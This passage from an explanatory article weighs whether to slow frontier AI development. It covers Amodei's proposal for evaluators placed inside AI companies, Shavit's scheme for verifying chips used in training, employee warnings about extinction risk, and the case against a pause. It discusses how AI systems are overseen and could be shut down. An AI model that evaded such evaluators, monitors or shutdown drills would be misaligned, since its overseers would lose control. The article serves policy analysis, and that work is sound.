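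The figures alone would not prove that a model was safe, because a quick check can be better than a long one. A developer could also make its figures look better by starting the first clock late or choosing easy checks, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep the records eventually.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

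1. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of their progress.
3. Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

Evaluators inside a company could help outsiders learn of a problem sooner, but their presence does not slow anything down. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the evaluators could ask questions, warn and publish, but not stop a training run. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can order it to act. Even supervisors with these powers can fail to prevent a collapse. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

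Some employees gave starker warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both know the technology well, and Coxon gave up his job. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and his remark about the missing plan concerns systems far more capable than moderately smarter ones.

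### What would outsiders have to verify?

Companies or countries that agreed to slow down would need to know whether the others were keeping their word. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Because inspectors cannot count ideas for better software the way they could count missiles, an agreement on AI would probably have to limit something physical, such as the computing power used in a training run.

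Large training runs need many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a copy of the numbers in the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and compare the saved copies with the training the developer had declared. If 1% of a developer's chips had worked on a secret project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

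Inspectors would first need to know where all the chips were, and developers would have to trust them with valuable secrets. Better software would also weaken the limit. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, after three years a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing as it did at first. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also need separate rules for using existing models, because a developer could stop training altogether and still run thousands of fast agents.

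### The case against a slowdown

Some people in the industry accept that there are dangers but don't want to slow down. They would rather improve the engineering inside companies and have independent evaluators check it, as auditors check accounts. This would be enough if safety work could keep up with new models. OpenAI's failure to act on its early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face suggests a lack of time is not always the problem.

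Opponents also argue that the most careful developers would lose ground to the least careful. Amodei shares part of this concern, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. He wrote that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely. An agreement among a few companies would not bind others, including those that release models for anyone to download. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country, but a weaker one to a delay of weeks, which leading companies accepted in 2026 without losing their position.

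A pause could also lead to a sudden jump afterwards. If computing power doubled every year while developers waited two years, they would restart with four times as much. They might then go through stages in months that would otherwise have taken years, with less time to learn from each. A steady limit on the pace of development would avoid this problem better than a complete stop.

Delay could also lead to deaths. If AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million preventable deaths. A million people is about 0.0125% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would therefore be expected to save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. This comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that the risk exists or that a year's delay would reduce it.

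Sandberg distinguishes dangers that last as long as a situation does, like nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons, from dangers that come from a change, such as the introduction of a powerful new technology. Moving slowly prolongs the first kind but gives people more time to prepare for the second. Suppose the world faces a 1% annual risk of catastrophe that advanced AI would remove, but introducing the AI carries a 10% risk of its own. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the 10% risk by more than about one percentage point.

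How much an extra year would help depends on the problem. Sandberg suggests that extra time helps most where people learn from experience, and may help less where they need foresight or a new idea. Supervisors of fast agents can learn a great deal from experience by studying incidents, finding out which alarms staff ignore, and practising shutting systems down. A year would help less against a danger that gave no warning before it became irreversible.
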